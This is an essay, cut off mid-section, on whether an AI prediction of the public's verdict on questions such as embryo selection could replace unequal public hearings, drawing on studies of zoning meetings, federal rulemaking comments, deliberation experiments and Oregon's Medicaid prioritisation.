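# Unequal participation in public deliberation, and whom an AI prediction of the public's verdict would speak for

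## The objection to public deliberation and the proposal to predict its result

Polygenic embryo selection means choosing among embryos after in vitro fertilization by their polygenic scores. To compute a score, a laboratory reads an embryo's DNA and adds up many small genetic effects to estimate the future child's chance of having a disease or a trait. Some clinics in the United States already provide these scores. Live Science (2026) named two companies that offer them, Nucleus and Herasight, and reported that Britain, Germany and France have banned the practice, though loopholes remain. It is hard to fault parents with Crohn's disease or schizophrenia who want to spare a child the same illness, but the same technique could let parents select for intelligence, athletic ability or skin tone. In November, Ilic (2026) pointed out in *Embryo testing* that tests now yield more information about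 an embryo than doctors can use. Nobody has settled where informing parents should stop and selection begin.

Whether to permit selection, and for which traits, is a moral question, and a verdict on it could come from a public process or from a prediction. A *public process* is a hearing, consultation, assembly or vote in which people take part in the decision themselves. A *predicted verdict* is an AI system's estimate of what a population would decide, made without asking all of its members. The two could give the same answer, such as "permit selection against serious disease and nothing else", and the dispute is over whether it matters how that answer was reached.

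Britain has tried public deliberation on related questions. Wellcome Connecting Science's *UK Citizens Jury on Genome Editing* describes a jury whose members learn intensively from experts, deliberate, vote on an ethical question and write recommendations for policymakers. The organizers wanted the views of patients with inherited genetic conditions, and chose jurors to match the patients whom the health service treats with genomic medicine. *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2026) announced a broader gathering of more than 100 people from across the country, who would consider the rule that laboratories may not study human embryos beyond 14 days.

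### How a language model can answer as someone else

The predicted route relies on language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It produces whole answers by repeatedly adding its predicted word to the text and predicting again. Further training makes it follow instructions, so a user can tell it to answer as some other person would. The user describes a person, such as a 64-year-old man with a secondary education who lives in a rural district, adds the question, and treats the reply as an estimate of what that man would say.

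Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, took this method much further. They gave models profiles of Korean citizens, each with a sex, age, education, region and short life story, and had every simulated citizen choose privately between two positions on a policy. They also built simulated citizens from the survey records of real people who had answered the opening questionnaire of a 2017 deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. Researchers call a model a digital twin when it receives data about one real person and has to answer as that person would. They then staged discussions in which six simulated citizens shared a transcript and each spoke once in each of three rounds. After every round, the researchers asked them the policy question again.

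The operator also needs an *aggregation rule*, such as majority vote, to turn the hundreds of simulated replies into one collective verdict.

The idea of settling moral questions in roughly this way predates the current models. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023) observed that systems such as ChatGPT already had to handle questions of value, such as what to tell a user who asks about abortion. Leike expected harder questions to follow, such as which scientific research to pursue.

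### The participation objection

Many people would leave the verdict on embryo selection to the public. Laboratory results cannot settle which traits parents should be allowed to choose, and geneticists' training gives them no special authority on that question. In *Inclusion and Democracy*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2000) argues more generally that everyone whose basic interests a policy affects should have a part in making it. Discussion should also help, because people who hear balanced information and opposing arguments may form a more considered view than they started with.

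Critics reply that this describes a process hardly anyone has seen. Their argument, the participation objection, runs as follows:

1. Real public processes give some people more say over the verdict than others.
2. The verdict of a public process has authority over those who disagree with it because everyone with standing had an equal say in reaching it.
3. So the verdict of a real public process lacks that authority.

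*Standing* here means being someone whose verdict must be included. *Authority* means that the losing side has a reason to accept the result other than fear of the penalty. A couple who wanted to select for height might accept a ban if their view had counted as much as anyone else's. They would have less reason to accept it if a well-funded association wrote the ban and they never heard about the hearing.

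The claim that people have an unequal say in public deliberation is factual, and attendance figures bear on it directly. Young's work helps interpret those figures. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, credits her with distinguishing two kinds of exclusion. In *external exclusion*, a person is kept out of the public process or does not turn up, so nobody voices her view. Young's examples were racial and ethnic minorities, women, working-class people and people with disabilities. In *internal exclusion*, a person is present, but others interrupt her, ignore her or give her little influence. Young thought that most people who worry about inclusion consider only the external kind.

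Internal exclusion is the subtler of the two because it can happen while everyone is polite. Participants may assume, without saying so, that a serious contribution is calm, general and free of personal feeling. Someone who speaks angrily or tells a story about her own child then carries less weight, however good her reasons are. Young denied that the calm style is neutral. As Chambers reports the argument, a claim to be dispassionate is often a rhetorical move that disguises an interest, and the speakers it disqualifies come overwhelmingly from less powerful groups. The two kinds of exclusion also reinforce each other. People who expect to be dismissed at a meeting tend to stay at home, so a failure to listen also reduces attendance.

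Deveaux's *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women* traces unequal participation to people's lives outside the meeting. They are supposed to deliberate as political equals, but they bring their private and social relations of subordination with them. A better chair or a longer agenda may reduce this inequality but will not remove it.

The premise about equal say is a moral one, and it is more plausible as a matter of degree. The more unequal the say, the weaker the verdict's claim on those who lost. If any inequality at all destroyed authority, no election or legislature would have any. The conclusion is therefore also a matter of degree, and it varies by person. A verdict on embryo selection might bind the professional couple who spoke at length but have a much weaker claim on the disabled adults whom nobody invited. The conclusion also doesn't imply that the verdict is mistaken, since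 an unfair hearing can still arrive at the right policy.

### Repair or replace

Even if the participation objection succeeds, it does not settle what governments should do next. They could repair the public process by choosing participants by lot, paying them for their time, providing interpreters, and training chairs to bring in people who have not spoken. Or they could replace the process with something that does not depend on who turns up, such as an AI prediction of the public's verdict. An AI system can produce an answer for people who missed the hearing, such as night-shift workers, as easily as for those who attended.

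The argument for replacement needs a further premise, this time about the predictor:

4. A predicted verdict would give the people whom public processes shortchange a more equal say than a repaired public process would.

This claim is demanding because it compares the predictor with the best reformed process a government could realistically run, so showing that today's hearings fail is not enough to support it. The predictor must also be accurate about people who avoid hearings, who may have written little that a model could learn from. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model absorbs the attitudes of the period in which its training text was written. It gives the example of a model trained on data from before 2018, which would miss the shift in social media users' worries about privacy in March of that year. This makes views on new technologies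 harder to predict, and attitudes toward a practice as new as embryo scoring may have barely formed. The claim also assumes that a person has a *say* when a machine estimates her view correctly, which the main reply to the proposal denies.

### The relocation objection

The *relocation objection* is that predicting the public's verdict moves the decision to those who build and direct the predictor, without including more people. They word the question, choose the data, decide whose views to simulate, pick the aggregation rule and decide whether to publish the result. Each choice can change the verdict, and the people the prediction is meant to represent make none of them.

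Agnew and colleagues made a version of this argument about research. Some scientists and companies had proposed replacing human participants with language models, citing diversity as one advantage because a model can play a member of any group on request. But a human participant can withhold data, opt out, complain or resist. When a model takes her place, she loses those powers and the developers, in the paper's word, "implicitly" gain control. The paper was about user studies and AI development, where each participant usually has less at stake than in lawmaking. The argument seems stronger for lawmaking, since a law binds people who never agreed to be studied.

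The objection also appeared in an older debate about what a superintelligent AI should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, proposed that it should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* includes a critic's complaint that whatever way you pick of combining people's wants, "you'll be the one saying how to combine it". It answers that somebody will have to choose in any case, and that some choices are much less self-serving than others, so a builder who extrapolates everybody's wishes on equal terms is behaving better than one who extrapolates only his friends'.

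That is a fair answer to the charge that all rules are equally selfish, but it does little against the relocation objection, because a considerate builder still holds the decision. Arbital describes a safeguard that critics could cite as evidence, since it would give the builders and their backers a veto that nobody else has. In case humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be monstrous, the system would also extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors alone, weighted by contribution, and let them approve or reject the result for everyone. They could not edit it, and a rejection would lead to a second attempt that leaves out the parts of people that would act without concern for others.

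A better answer for defenders of prediction is that public processes have directors too. Someone chose patients for the genome-editing jury and people from across the country for the summit on the 14-day rule, and someone wrote the briefing papers. If directing a process were the same as deciding its result, every assembly would just move the decision to its organizers. So the relocation objection, like the premise it attacks, has to be comparative. It must show that the builders of a predictor have more control over the verdict than the organizers of a hearing do, or control that is harder to see and contest. There is some reason to think they do. Jurors can tell the organizers that the question is a bad one, walk out, or write a recommendation the organizers did not want. A simulated juror can generate the same protest, but the operator can delete it and run the program again.

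*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) warns that language models and similar techniques can be criticized for conflicting with core democratic demands, which could undermine the legitimacy of high-stakes decisions that rest on them. It finds a trade-off even in helpful uses such as translation. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) is less critical of using models to summarize and translate, but argues that accountable people should make the decisions.

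The relocation objection and the participation objection share the moral premise that authority comes from everyone having an equal say. Someone who rejects hearings because the wealthy dominate them therefore cannot easily accept a replacement directed by a handful of engineers and officials.

### Three meanings of inclusion

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "inclusion", which can mean three things. Suppose a woman with Crohn's disease wants the law to permit embryo selection against it. She has *presence* if she attends the public discussion, in person or remotely. She has *influence* if what she says or how she votes can change the outcome. She has *correct representation* if the account of public opinion that reaches the decision-makers includes her view and states it accurately.

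She can have presence, influence or correct representation without the other two. If the chair thanks her and moves on, she has only presence. If she donates to a lobby that wins the argument but misdescribes her view, she has a little influence but is not correctly represented. If a good opinion survey records her view exactly but no one in the ministry reads it, she has only correct representation. External exclusion deprives people of presence, and internal exclusion deprives them of influence. Either can make the record of public opinion inaccurate.

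Agnew and colleagues define the terms more strictly. Following Sherry Arnstein's classic work on public planning, they use "inclusion" only for the sharing of power. By "representation" they mean an active effort to understand people's needs and respond to them, which requires more than an estimate that matches people's views. If the woman changes her mind in May, a prediction that was right in March will be out of date, and she may have no way of telling anyone.

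A predictor could plausibly represent someone who never attends anything correctly, but she would still be absent from the discussion. It would give her influence only if some authority had undertaken to act on the result, and even then only through an estimate she may never have seen. Nobody would interrupt a simulated version of her, but she would lose the chance to be acknowledged by other participants, however accurate the prediction. Young held that participants in a discussion should explicitly acknowledge the people they hope to persuade, and she gave a whole section of her book to greeting. Chambers was puzzled by this at first but came to think it important, because deliberation consists of people speaking to each other as well as exchanging reasons.

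### Three things to predict

"What the public would decide" is just as ambiguous, and an AI system could aim at any of three targets.

The simplest target is *present opinion*, what people think now. Researchers can ask about it directly, as Awad, Colombatto and colleagues did in a large survey across countries, *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*. They caution that people's stated willingness to use a test may not match what they would do with real results, so even present opinion depends on which question researchers ask. A predictor of present opinion works like an opinion poll that also estimates the answers of people who weren't polled.

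*Opinion after discussion* is what people would think once they had heard the evidence and argued with each other. A parent who starts out in favor of selecting for intelligence might change her mind after an hour with a disabled adult. Jang and colleagues separate two requirements for predicting this, and a system could meet one without meeting the other. The simulated citizens must start from the real population's opinions, and their discussion must affect their final opinions.

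*Fully informed opinion* is what people would think if they knew all the relevant facts, had weighed every argument and understood their own motives. This is the target of coherent extrapolated volition. *Idealization* means correcting a person's present view for missing facts, poor reasoning or lack of discussion, to estimate what they would think without those defects. In one of Arbital's examples, a friend asks you for orange juice, not knowing that the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring lemonade. Hardly anyone would object to idealization here. In another example, a man who wants to outlaw green shoes believes his motives are good, but would drop the cause if he saw how much bitterness lay behind it. In that case, the predictor overrules what the man says based on a theory about him.

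These targets differ in how well researchers can check a prediction. They can test a prediction of present opinion by asking a sample of the people concerned. They can test a prediction of opinion after discussion by convening a real assembly and comparing the results, though this is somewhat expensive. But nobody has ever been fully informed in Arbital's sense, so researchers have no one to ask, and it would be very hard to detect whether a builder had got the answer wrong or deliberately distorted it. The relocation objection is therefore strongest against the most ambitious target.

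According to the participation objection, real hearings give some people more say than others. A system that accurately predicted what the next hearing would decide would reproduce that inequality. A replacement for hearings would therefore have to predict what people would conclude if everyone had an equal say in the discussion. If the critics are right about real public processes, a model would have few or no records of such discussions to learn from.

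## Measuring who takes part and who is heard

The participation objection rests on the factual premise that real public processes give some people more say over the verdict than others. Anyone can audit a particular process for this by comparing the participants with the population that the decision affects, comparing the two groups' views, and checking whether the difference changed the outcome.

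A process can fail one step and pass another. Retired people might fill a hearing on embryo selection but split over it the same way the country does. Or the speakers might be far more hostile to selection than everyone else, but the ministry might ignore them. The objection is strongest when a process fails all three.

A simple measure for the first step is the *representation ratio*, which is a group's share of participants divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means that the group took part in proportion to its numbers, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it took part at half that rate. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2018), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, provide the figures for a worked example. In the town of Arlington, Massachusetts, 39% of residents rented their homes, but renters were only 22% of the 85 people who spoke at meetings about new housing:

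renters' representation ratio = 22% ÷ 39% = 0.56

Homeowners made up the other 78% of speakers and 61% of the town, so their ratio was 1.28. A homeowner was therefore about 2.3 times as likely to speak as a renter (1.28 / 0.56). About 19 of the 85 speakers were renters, and 33 would have matched renters' share of the town. The sample is small, but the usual margin of error for 85 speakers puts the renters' ratio between 0.34 and 0.79, still well below 1.

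The larger a group's share of the population, the lower its maximum ratio. Homeowners' ratio in Arlington could never exceed 1.64 (100 ÷ 61), even at a meeting with no renters, while a group that made up 2% of the town could reach 50. A majority can therefore dominate a meeting almost totally and still have a modest ratio, so it is safer to look at the missing group's ratio. The choice of population also matters. A ratio based on the town's residents leaves out most of the people who would move into a new building, because they live somewhere else.

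Even the number of participants can be wrong. The US government collects public comments on proposed regulations through regulations.gov. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a box on the comment form where anyone attaching a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999. The site added that number to the public total. When Marcum and Haddad tried it, one count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was a little over 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the box in September 2026.

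### Who speaks about housing in Massachusetts

The Arlington figures come from a larger study of 97 cities and towns around Boston, where a planning or zoning board must review any housing project that the local zoning code does not already allow. Residents may speak at the review meetings. State law requires detailed minutes, and most towns in the area take this to include the name and address of every member of the public who spoke. This gave the researchers an unusually complete record of who spoke.

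Einstein and colleagues collected the minutes from 2015 to 2017 and kept the discussions of projects with more than one home. They coded each comment as supportive, opposed or neutral, and noted the speaker's reasons. Then they looked up the speakers in the state's voter file, a list of registered voters that records age, sex, party, registration date and which elections each person voted in. The minutes were full of misspellings, so they used software that accepts near matches and reviewed the results by hand. They found 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers, or 83%.

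The speakers were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other registered voters. They had been registered at their address for 17 years versus 12, and had voted in half of recent elections versus about a quarter. Women were 51.3% of registered voters but 43.3% of speakers. Party made no difference to who spoke. The voter file does not record income, race or disability, so the study could not measure those gaps, and its comparison group excludes people who aren't registered to vote. The homeownership figures cover only Arlington, where the researchers checked the speakers against property records.

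On the second step of the audit, 63% of comments opposed the proposed housing, 14.6% supported it, and the rest were neutral. The boards heard from many older men, but among those who spoke, neither age nor sex predicted opposition, and women were somewhat less likely than men to speak in support. Reweighting the comments so that women and the young counted in proportion to their numbers would therefore have barely changed the skew. This suggests that demographic data alone may not be enough to correct a public process or predict its result.

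The researchers attribute the unequal participation to incentives. A new building imposes noise, traffic and perhaps a lower house price on a few neighbors, who therefore have a strong reason to spend an evening at a meeting. Its benefits are spread thinly over everyone who rents or buys in the region. Someone who might live there one day may not know about the project and has no vote in the town. The notices make this worse, since many towns mail them to the owners of neighboring properties but not to the tenants.

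To gauge wider public opinion, the researchers used a 2010 Massachusetts referendum on whether to repeal Chapter 40B, a law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning in towns where such housing is scarce. In the towns studied, 56% voted to keep the law, while about 15% of comments supported new housing, a gap of about 40 percentage points. In Cambridge, 80% voted to keep the law and 40% of comments supported new housing.

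This comparison is suggestive, but it is not enough on its own to establish the second step. The referendum took place at least five years before the meetings, and the people who vote in referendums are not a cross-section of residents either. Dropping the neutral comments raises support at the meetings from 15% to 19%, which narrows the gap slightly. A more serious problem is that the referendum measured support for a statewide law, while the meeting comments were about particular buildings on particular streets. Einstein and colleagues expect some people who like affordable housing in the abstract to oppose projects near them, so some of the 40-point gap probably comes from this difference in subject rather than from a difference between speakers and everyone else. They reply that the test is, if anything, a tough one, because affordable housing usually attracts more opposition than ordinary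 housing. A cleaner test would ask a random sample of the same town's residents about the same project.

In the third step, they followed projects through the minutes. In Cambridge, a developer wanted to turn an abandoned warehouse into four homes. After neighbors objected, the board asked for studies of the parking and the soil, and the developer came back three months later with three homes and twice as many parking spaces for each. In Worcester, a poorer city, neighbors opposed 36 condominiums. The developer cut the number to 24, but the neighbors still objected, and he withdrew. These cases show that speakers can change outcomes, but not how often they do. Every town in the state must hold such hearings, so the researchers could not compare towns with and without them. They also asked 115 mayors across the country whether majority opinion or a small group with strong views had more influence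 on housing development, and 60% chose the small group.

The public may not see unequal participation as a fault. In *Who Should Make Decisions?*, de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer (2023) asked 13,619 residents of 57 American cities who deserved priority in speaking at a meeting about housing in their neighborhood. Of those who had received no information about who usually attends, 76% picked a long-time homeowner, 51% a long-term renter and only 10% a resident of a nearby city who hoped to move in. Information about how unequal participation is raised the share who picked any renter by only 2.7 points, from 61%. The participation objection assumes that everyone with standing should have an equal say, but many residents seem to think that long-time residents deserve a greater say or that outsiders have no standing.

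### Whether easier access closes the gap

If travel and childcare kept people away, moving the meetings online should have brought them in. In *Still Muted*, Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021) tested this by studying meetings held online in the same Massachusetts towns between March and September 2020, during the pandemic. They matched 798 speakers from 76 towns to a voter file and to estimates of each voter's race. A data company had linked the file to property records, so they could measure homeownership in every town.

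The online meetings differed very little from the in-person ones. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among online speakers than among voters in general, the share of people over 50 was 22 points higher, and the share of white people was 13 points higher. Of the comments made online, 61% were opposed and 13% were supportive, compared with about 14% supportive at the in-person meetings.

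Convenience may still matter. The pandemic hit renters, young families and Black and Hispanic residents especially hard, and these are the people an easier format was supposed to help. Online meetings were also new, so many residents may not have known about them, and they can still last three hours. But the researchers also point out that 2020 was a year of intense political mobilization over race, which should have encouraged participation. They think people stay away mostly because they lack interest, trust in government or any expectation of making a difference, and less because of practical barriers.

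Evidence from Lakewood, Colorado, points the other way. *Virtual public meetings see increase in public participation*, from ICMA, an association of local government managers, reports that the city let residents read the documents and comment online during the week before a meeting. After three years, participation had risen by over 800%, and among people under 35 it was 100 times its earlier in-person level. If those figures share a baseline, total participation rose about ninefold, so people under 35 can have been no more than about a tenth of participants before. The figures are the city's own and don't show whether the new participants held different views. Commenting at any time in a week is a much bigger change than watching the same long meeting from home, which may explain the contrast with Massachusetts.

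Reformers could also change which decision the public discusses. The American Planning Association's *When More Participation Isn't Better* argues for concentrating public input on the town's overall plan, then letting projects that fit it go ahead without individual hearings. This follows from the incentive explanation, because a plan for a whole town has no next-door neighbors with a special reason to take part. Choosing participants by lot would address the same problem more directly.

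### Business and the writing of federal rules

Neighbors at a zoning meeting mostly speak for themselves, but much of the public comment on national regulations comes from organizations. Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency. Under a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency must publish a draft rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. In *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee (2019) points out that the law gives the public a right to participate but no right to influence the result.

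*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), an earlier study by Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee, analyzed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters affected the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a similar pattern in a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of ninety rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms filed the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. The people the rules were meant to protect, and their organizations, filed only a few general comments.

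In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided environmental rules into single legal requirements, such as a reporting deadline or a pollution limit, and used language models to match comments to them. Agencies revised 69% of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, and 52% of the others. Much of that difference seems to arise because rules that attract many comments also change more overall. Within a single rule, the effect of comments was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The side commenters took also made no clear difference. Agencies revised 62% of the requirements that someone opposed and 68% of those that someone supported.

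Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises mainly before the agency responds, because some would-be commenters lack the resources to find the requirement that matters and write an objection in time. Commenters addressed fewer than 6% of the requirements. These results point more toward external exclusion, although they do not refute the older finding. Fan and Yao counted a requirement as revised whether it changed in the direction a company wanted or in the opposite one. They also had to guess from the comments' titles whether an organization or an individual had written them, and a stricter method left too few organizations to analyze.

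Mass comment campaigns may do little on their own to offset the influence of corporate lawyers on agencies. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to answer public comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law requires an agency to address the substance of the arguments but not to consider how many comments it receives. Campaigns could still work through elected politicians, who do care about numbers. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, finds that coalitions do better when they mobilize more members of Congress. However, public interest coalitions run most of the campaigns, while legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

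### Whether the rich get their way

Wealth may also affect outcomes in ways that don't depend on who attends meetings. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure this across American national policy in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, recorded which side the major interest groups took, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

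Middle-income opinion predicted policy fairly well on its own. But when Gilens and Page put it into one statistical model with affluent opinion and interest groups, its effect fell almost to zero, while the other two effects stayed large. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent people favored it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did.

Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the data and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Because the two groups' opinions move together so closely, their effects are also hard to separate statistically, and Omar Bashir argued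 in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that the original model was prone to underestimate the influence of the middle class.

These criticisms weaken the claim that the rich rule, but part of the original worry remains. Gilens and Page had already accepted that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but thought this happened because the affluent wanted them too. If they are right, a middle-income voter gets policies she likes without influencing them, and would find this out only when the two groups disagreed. Counting how often each group wins also treats a narrow disagreement over a minor program the same as a wide one over taxes. And the overlap in preferences is an average across many issues, so it doesn't show that the groups would agree on a question like embryo selection, where only some people could afford the service.

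### Who gets heard inside the room

Attendance figures cannot detect internal exclusion, but the representation ratio is easy to adapt for this by dividing a group's share of the speaking time by its share of the participants. If women are half the population but 40% of a panel, and do 30% of the talking, their ratio is 0.8 for attendance and 0.75 for speech. Multiplying the two gives 0.6, which is their share of the talking relative to their share of the population. This is a larger shortfall than either ratio shows alone.

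Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker measured speech in this way in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), and Karpowitz and Mendelberg expanded the work in *The Silent Sex* (2014). They formed 94 groups of five strangers and asked each group to agree on a principle for redistributing income, which would apply to the money members earned in the experiment. Each group had between zero and five women. Some groups had to decide unanimously and others by majority vote. The researchers recorded who spoke and for how long, and afterward asked members which of them had been most influential.

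Women spoke much less than an equal share when they were in the minority and the group decided by majority vote. They also faced more hostile interruptions in these groups. The gap disappeared when women were numerous under majority rule or few under unanimity. Unanimity probably helps because a group that needs everyone's consent has to find out what its quiet members think, while a group that needs three votes out of five can ignore two people. But unanimity protects whichever side is outnumbered, so it favored men in groups with a majority of women.

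Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, they could show that group composition and voting rule caused the difference, which cannot be done with the Massachusetts minutes. But a one-off discussion among five strangers in a laboratory lacks the chair, the reputations and the old quarrels of a town meeting. The finding is still mildly encouraging for designers of a public process, since a voting rule is easy to change. It also means that inviting women in proportion to their numbers may not give them an equal say.

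In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders had drawn the bleaker conclusion that deliberation requires people to respect one another as sources of reasons, but that this respect is unequally distributed. Sanders used the term "epistemological authority" for the ability to get others to take one's arguments seriously. The evidence came partly from American juries, where men talked more than women and jurors tended to choose high-status men as leaders. Sanders argued that even excellent arguments will not help people with less of this authority, and shared Young's worry that the demand for calm discussion discredits them further.

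The Massachusetts minutes contain many examples that fit this argument. Many speakers were lawyers, engineers or architects, and cited zoning statutes by name. One man had commissioned his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars. Einstein and colleagues report that the mayor of Milwaukee liked to remark after hearings there, "I didn't realize everyone on the East Side was an architect." A tenant who just thinks the rent is too high might well keep quiet among such speakers.

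Young wanted deliberation to recognize more kinds of speech. Sanders thought it premature to make deliberation the democratic ideal, and proposed testimony as an alternative, in which people state their own experience and others listen without first requiring common ground. Testimony would make it easier to speak, but it is less clear that it would equalize influence, because an official who discounts a woman's argument can discount her testimony too. The experiments also count against the most pessimistic reading of Sanders, since the same kinds of people spoke more equally under a different rule.

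### Good reasons from unrepresentative speakers

A defender of hearings could accept nearly all of this and still say it doesn't matter, because the purpose of a hearing is to collect reasons rather than count votes. A street floods no matter who reports it, and a wealthy retired engineer may be the best person to explain why. On this view, a board should ask whether the points raised are sound and whether other residents would recognize them as their own, and it can ignore the representation ratio. American rulemaking law takes roughly this approach when it requires agencies to answer arguments and ignore how many comments favor each side.

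Almost a quarter of the opposing comments in Massachusetts cited traffic and almost 15% cited flooding, often mentioning specific streets and basements. Renters who were absent could share these concerns. A board that dismissed the concerns because of who raised them would make worse decisions.

Unequal participation is a problem because different people bring different reasons. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) assembles 42.3 million comments on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and uses language models to classify the concerns in them. Safety was the main concern in 39% of labor unions' claims, compared with 2% of industry's, 1.4% of individuals' and 0.7% of law firms'. Part of this gap exists because unions comment on different rules, but groups that commented on the same rule also framed it differently. Without the unions, the agencies would have lost much of the case for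 safety as well as the unions' support. In Massachusetts, the people who mentioned affordability were mainly the few who supported new housing. Often the only person to speak in favor was the developer, whom people don't expect to be impartial.

A board also has to weigh the reasons it hears. Suppose everybody in town agrees that a new building would worsen traffic and lower rents. They could still disagree over whether cheaper rent is worth a slower drive, and a list of sound points won't settle that. A board that hears twenty people on traffic and one on rent may get a distorted sense of how much each matters, even if everything it heard was true. So the reply works best for questions of fact, such as whether a drain has enough capacity, and is weakest for questions like embryo selection, where people disagree largely about how much weight to give considerations that everyone already knows.

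### Comments written with AI

Language models can now draft a comment for anyone in seconds. This might bring in people who lack the time or confidence to write one, but it might equally help people who are already organized send more. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that recent energy projects and environmental rules had attracted large volumes of comments, often produced with automation and AI, and that some agencies were considering ways to screen them out.

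The flood has not reached every proceeding. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports a check of 144 comments in two proceedings of the Federal Communications Commission, using software that detects AI writing. The software rated 131 as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. These were technical matters that interested mainly companies and trade groups, so they are the last place to look for a mass campaign, and such software makes mistakes. (The institute had an AI model write the post.)

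The best evidence on who benefits from a language model's help comes from an experiment in *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026). Participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a model's help and some without. Those with help found the writing easier, whatever their education, but did not report understanding the policy any better. Reviewers rated their comments more highly. The model helped less educated people no more than others, so the gap between them stayed the same.

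Whether that helps the less educated depends on how officials read comments. If an agency takes seriously every comment above some minimum standard, improving everyone's comments will bring more comments from the less educated up to that standard, as Arsenault and Kreps hope. If officials have time for only the best hundred, an equal improvement for all won't change whose comments they consider. And if all comments look equally polished, officials may rely on other signals, such as a well-known letterhead.

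The models may also change what people say. Spangher and colleagues had several language models comment on proposed rules from 558 proceedings, and compared their comments with those written by people. Where a model and a human commenter addressed the same point, most of the models agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labor unions. One model agreed with unions only 26% of the time. Human commenters also disagreed with unions fairly often, but less often than the models did. The models also objected to proposals less often than people did. Only 5% of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed the proposal outright, compared with 30% of human claims, and it hardly ever argued from personal experience.

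Instructing the models in this test to write as a labor advocate, or as a member of some other group, did not remove the skew. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. They also had no real person's opinion to work from, and a user with firm views could presumably push back. A user with half-formed views might accept a draft that asks for a small procedural change when her real complaint was that the rule would get someone hurt. She would then be present in the record, perhaps for the first time, but not correctly represented. No one has yet compared the representation ratios of real commenters before and after these tools arrived, so it is unknown whether AI has narrowed the gap in who takes part.

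## A worked case: Oregon's attempt to compute public priorities for medical care, 1989 to 1993

From 1989 to 1993, Oregon tried to settle by calculation the moral question of which medical treatments to fund for its poorest residents, since it could not afford them all. It planned to ask residents what they valued, put the answers into a formula, and fund treatments in the resulting order. The attempt used no AI, but it had most of the parts of a predicted verdict: data on people's views, an aggregation rule, and a small group of people who chose both. It is also unusually well documented, because Congress and the federal health department examined it closely.

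The money came from Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people, which states run and the federal government partly funds. In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped Medicaid payments for organ transplants. Roggin (1994), in *The “Oregon Plan” and the ADA*, gives the reasoning: $1.1 million would pay for transplants for about 11 people a year or prenatal care for over 1,500 women. Soon afterward a seven-year-old boy with leukemia, Coby Howard, died while his family was still raising the $100,000 for a bone marrow transplant that Medicaid no longer covered. (The transplant might not have saved him, since his leukemia was not in remission.)

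John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, concluded from the episode that Oregon had no policy. *Stalled on the Road to Health Care Reform* (Vachiere, 1994) recounts that he wanted to know where the next dollar of the health budget should go, and why the state paid for costly services for a few people while others got nothing. About 450,000 Oregonians had no health insurance. A legislature that needs to save money can drop people from Medicaid, pay doctors less or cover fewer treatments. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) reports that Kitzhaber thought covering fewer treatments was the least bad option, provided that the state cut the least useful treatments first.

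The 1989 law therefore offered Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line and created a Health Services Commission to rank treatments from most to least important. The commission had 11 unpaid members: five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four people representing consumers and purchasers of care. The legislature's budget would determine how far down the list Medicaid coverage extended. Legislators could move that cutoff but could not reorder the list, according to a later history by two of the commission's staff (DiPrete and Coffman, *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*). A lobby for one disease would therefore gain nothing by bargaining with a senator over its rank.

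### The meetings

The law also required the commission to hold community meetings and build a consensus on values. Between January and March 1990, the commission and a nonprofit group held 47 meetings, and just over 1,000 people came. Participants discussed in small groups which values should guide spending, then met as one group to look for agreement.

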